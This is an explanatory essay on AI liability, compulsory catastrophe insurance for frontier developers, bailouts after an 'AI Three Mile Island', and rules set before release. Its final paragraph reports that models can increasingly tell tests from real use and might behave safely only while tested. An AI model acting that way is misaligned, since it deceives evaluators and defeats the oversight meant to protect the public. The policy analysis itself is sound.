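Trout does not think this is the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for customers and the optimism of start-up founders. The company that moves fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Safety research also costs a lot at the start, and rivals can copy many of its findings.

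### What will insurers cover?

Ordinary business insurance probably covers most of the small losses AI has caused so far, although few policies mention AI. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect ordinary policies to pay for things like chatbot mistakes and copyright claims. If a policy's wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

Insurers have started to remove this unintended cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A few companies, including Armilla, Testudo, Munich Re and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sell policies designed for AI. When Trout wrote in late 2025, these policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving the AI product itself.

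A catastrophe would be largely uninsured. Trout says it is "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. These policies also cap what the insurer pays for any single mistake, however many people sue over it.

The developers themselves seem to have little insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only about 6% of what the CrowdStrike outage cost large US companies. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims.

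More cover would be expensive. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. He expects hardly anyone would sell a policy much above $500 million unless the government intervened.

### Could compulsory insurance help?

Trout argues that making developers buy insurance could reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but only if the scheme is narrow. He thinks a broader scheme would achieve little.

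| | Broad scheme | Trout's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes, including those insurers usually exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | A financially strong outside insurer, preferably a mutual |

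Under the broad scheme, insurers could offer cheap policies and wait to see what claims came in. With a $2 billion catastrophe, the first claim might ruin them, so they would have to study each developer beforehand. Trout would also stop developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, which would have little reason to challenge its parent.

He wants the developers to form a mutual insurer. It could borrow engineers from its members, who know far more about AI than insurers do, and pay for safety research that would benefit all of them. If the developers refused, the government could make existing insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

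The price of mandatory insurance alone probably wouldn't make developers much more careful. Suppose a $2 billion policy cost the safest developer 6% of the cover each year and the most careless one 10%. The difference would be $80 million a year, or about two days of the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025. But the insurer could also refuse to cover a developer that skipped important precautions. Because developers could not legally operate without cover, this would give the insurer much the same power as a licensing agency.

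The developers would own this insurer, so each would share the cost of a rival's disaster and have reason to restrain reckless rivals. But they might all prefer lenient rules that let them release models quickly. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer works alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down, and an AI mutual would probably need a similar regulator.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical of AI insurance because of what happened with cyber insurance. According to Trout, they argue that AI insurers would struggle, as cyber insurers have, to tell which customers are safer, and might add so many exclusions that their policies cover little. Trout replies that insurers can require specific precautions without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk, and that even crude premiums that rise with the scale of a business would discourage developers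 from deploying AI too widely.

Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts seem most convincing for ordinary policies sold to thousands of businesses, and less so for an insurer that could inspect a few large customers, as nuclear insurers do. But nuclear reactors run for decades with few changes to their basic design. AI developers release new models several times a year, so an inspection could be out of date within months.

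Gabriel Weil, a law professor, puts more emphasis on changing liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that courts should hold developers liable for some harms even if the developers were not careless. He also proposed extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, because a developer may be unable to pay after an actual catastrophe.

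Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage because of a flaw that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe instead. The expected cost of that catastrophe was $500 million, so under Weil's approach the developer might owe $510 million. Developers would then have a strong reason to look for such flaws before anything went wrong.

Nobody could be confident in the 1 in 10,000 figure. If the true chance were one in a million, the extra damages should be only $5 million. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the harm, and at 1 in 10,000 they would be fifty times the compensation. The approach also depends on a smaller accident happening first.

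Weil also supports compulsory insurance but, according to Trout, would prefer it to pay only after a developer had used up its own assets. The developer would then have more to lose. Trout thinks the order of payment matters less, because he doesn't see developers' inability to pay as the main reason they take too little care.

### What would an "AI Three Mile Island" do?

Trout warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", a frightening and widely reported accident, could harm every AI developer, as the original harmed nuclear operators. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, including many that had no accident. A government that couldn't tell which AI models shared a dangerous flaw might halt them all. Careful developers would then lose business along with the careless one, so the market would not favour them.

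More developers make such an accident more likely, even if all of them mean well. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 19% with two developers and 41% with five. Trout notes that this problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, gives developers a reason to share information and check one another's decisions.

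The developer at fault would be more likely to suffer alone if investigators could quickly trace the accident to its model. Its customers could then move to a competitor, and many of them already pay one. This would be the best outcome for a careful rival, although the rival would need enough computing power to serve the new customers.

The government might instead rescue the developer because the economy or the armed forces depended on it. Trout points out that this help could come as a cheap loan, a generous contract or emergency services that the developer never pays for, rather than an open bailout. Developers who expect such help have less reason to avoid a disaster. Trout's brief look at the Deepwater Horizon spill suggests that the companies responsible received little help of this kind, but he thinks the question needs more research.

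A government can keep a company's services running without protecting its shareholders from losses. In 2008 the US government lent the insurance group AIG $85 billion and took nearly 80% of the company in return. AIG kept operating, but its shareholders lost most of their money. A law could require similar terms for any AI developer the government rescues. It would have to be passed before a crisis, because officials in the middle of one might accept any terms that kept the models running.

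Trout notes that a harsh public backlash and a rescue each make the other less likely. Which one follows a disaster may depend on how easily the country can do without the developer. If only one developer has failed, others can replace it, so there is little need to protect its owners. If officials have lost confidence in every developer's models, they may have to choose between shutting down services that many businesses rely on and leaving dangerous models in use.

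### What if the penalty would come too late?

Some disasters could be too large for any penalty to matter. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An engineered virus could keep spreading long after the developer had withdrawn its model or gone bankrupt. Some experts also think advanced AI could cause human extinction, which would leave no one to award or collect damages.

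Markets cannot select against the risk of a disaster that kills everyone, because no one would survive to compare the companies. Suppose careless developers run a 1% yearly risk of such a disaster and careful ones run a 0.1% risk. As long as anyone is alive to compare them, neither group will have caused one, and the careless developers may have grown faster.

Shavell explained in 1984 that lawsuits have an advantage over safety rules when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that rules have the advantage when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. AI developers do know more about their risks than regulators, but both conditions that favor rules hold for the worst AI disasters. The threat of a lawsuit becomes a weaker deterrent as the potential disaster gets larger.

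A rule set in advance can stop a developer from taking a risk, regardless of how much it could pay for the harm afterwards. For example, the law could require outside tests before a developer trains or releases a very capable model. It could also set minimum security standards to prevent theft, or forbid developers from publishing a model that anyone could use to make a biological weapon. But a national rule can't bind developers in other countries, so it would protect the public fully only if other governments adopted it too.

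A government could also charge for the risk in advance. Trout has suggested that it insure disasters too large for private insurers to cover, with premiums that depend on how dangerous each developer's work is. If a developer had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster, the premium would be $1.6 billion a year. The government could spend the money on safety research. But as with Weil's extra damages, nobody knows the true probability. If it were ten times higher, the premium should be $16 billion.

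Approval before release would face a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous model could behave safely in testing but not after release. If developers had to show that a model was acceptably safe, as drug companies do for a medicine, a developer that couldn't would have to delay release, even if nobody had shown that its model was dangerous.
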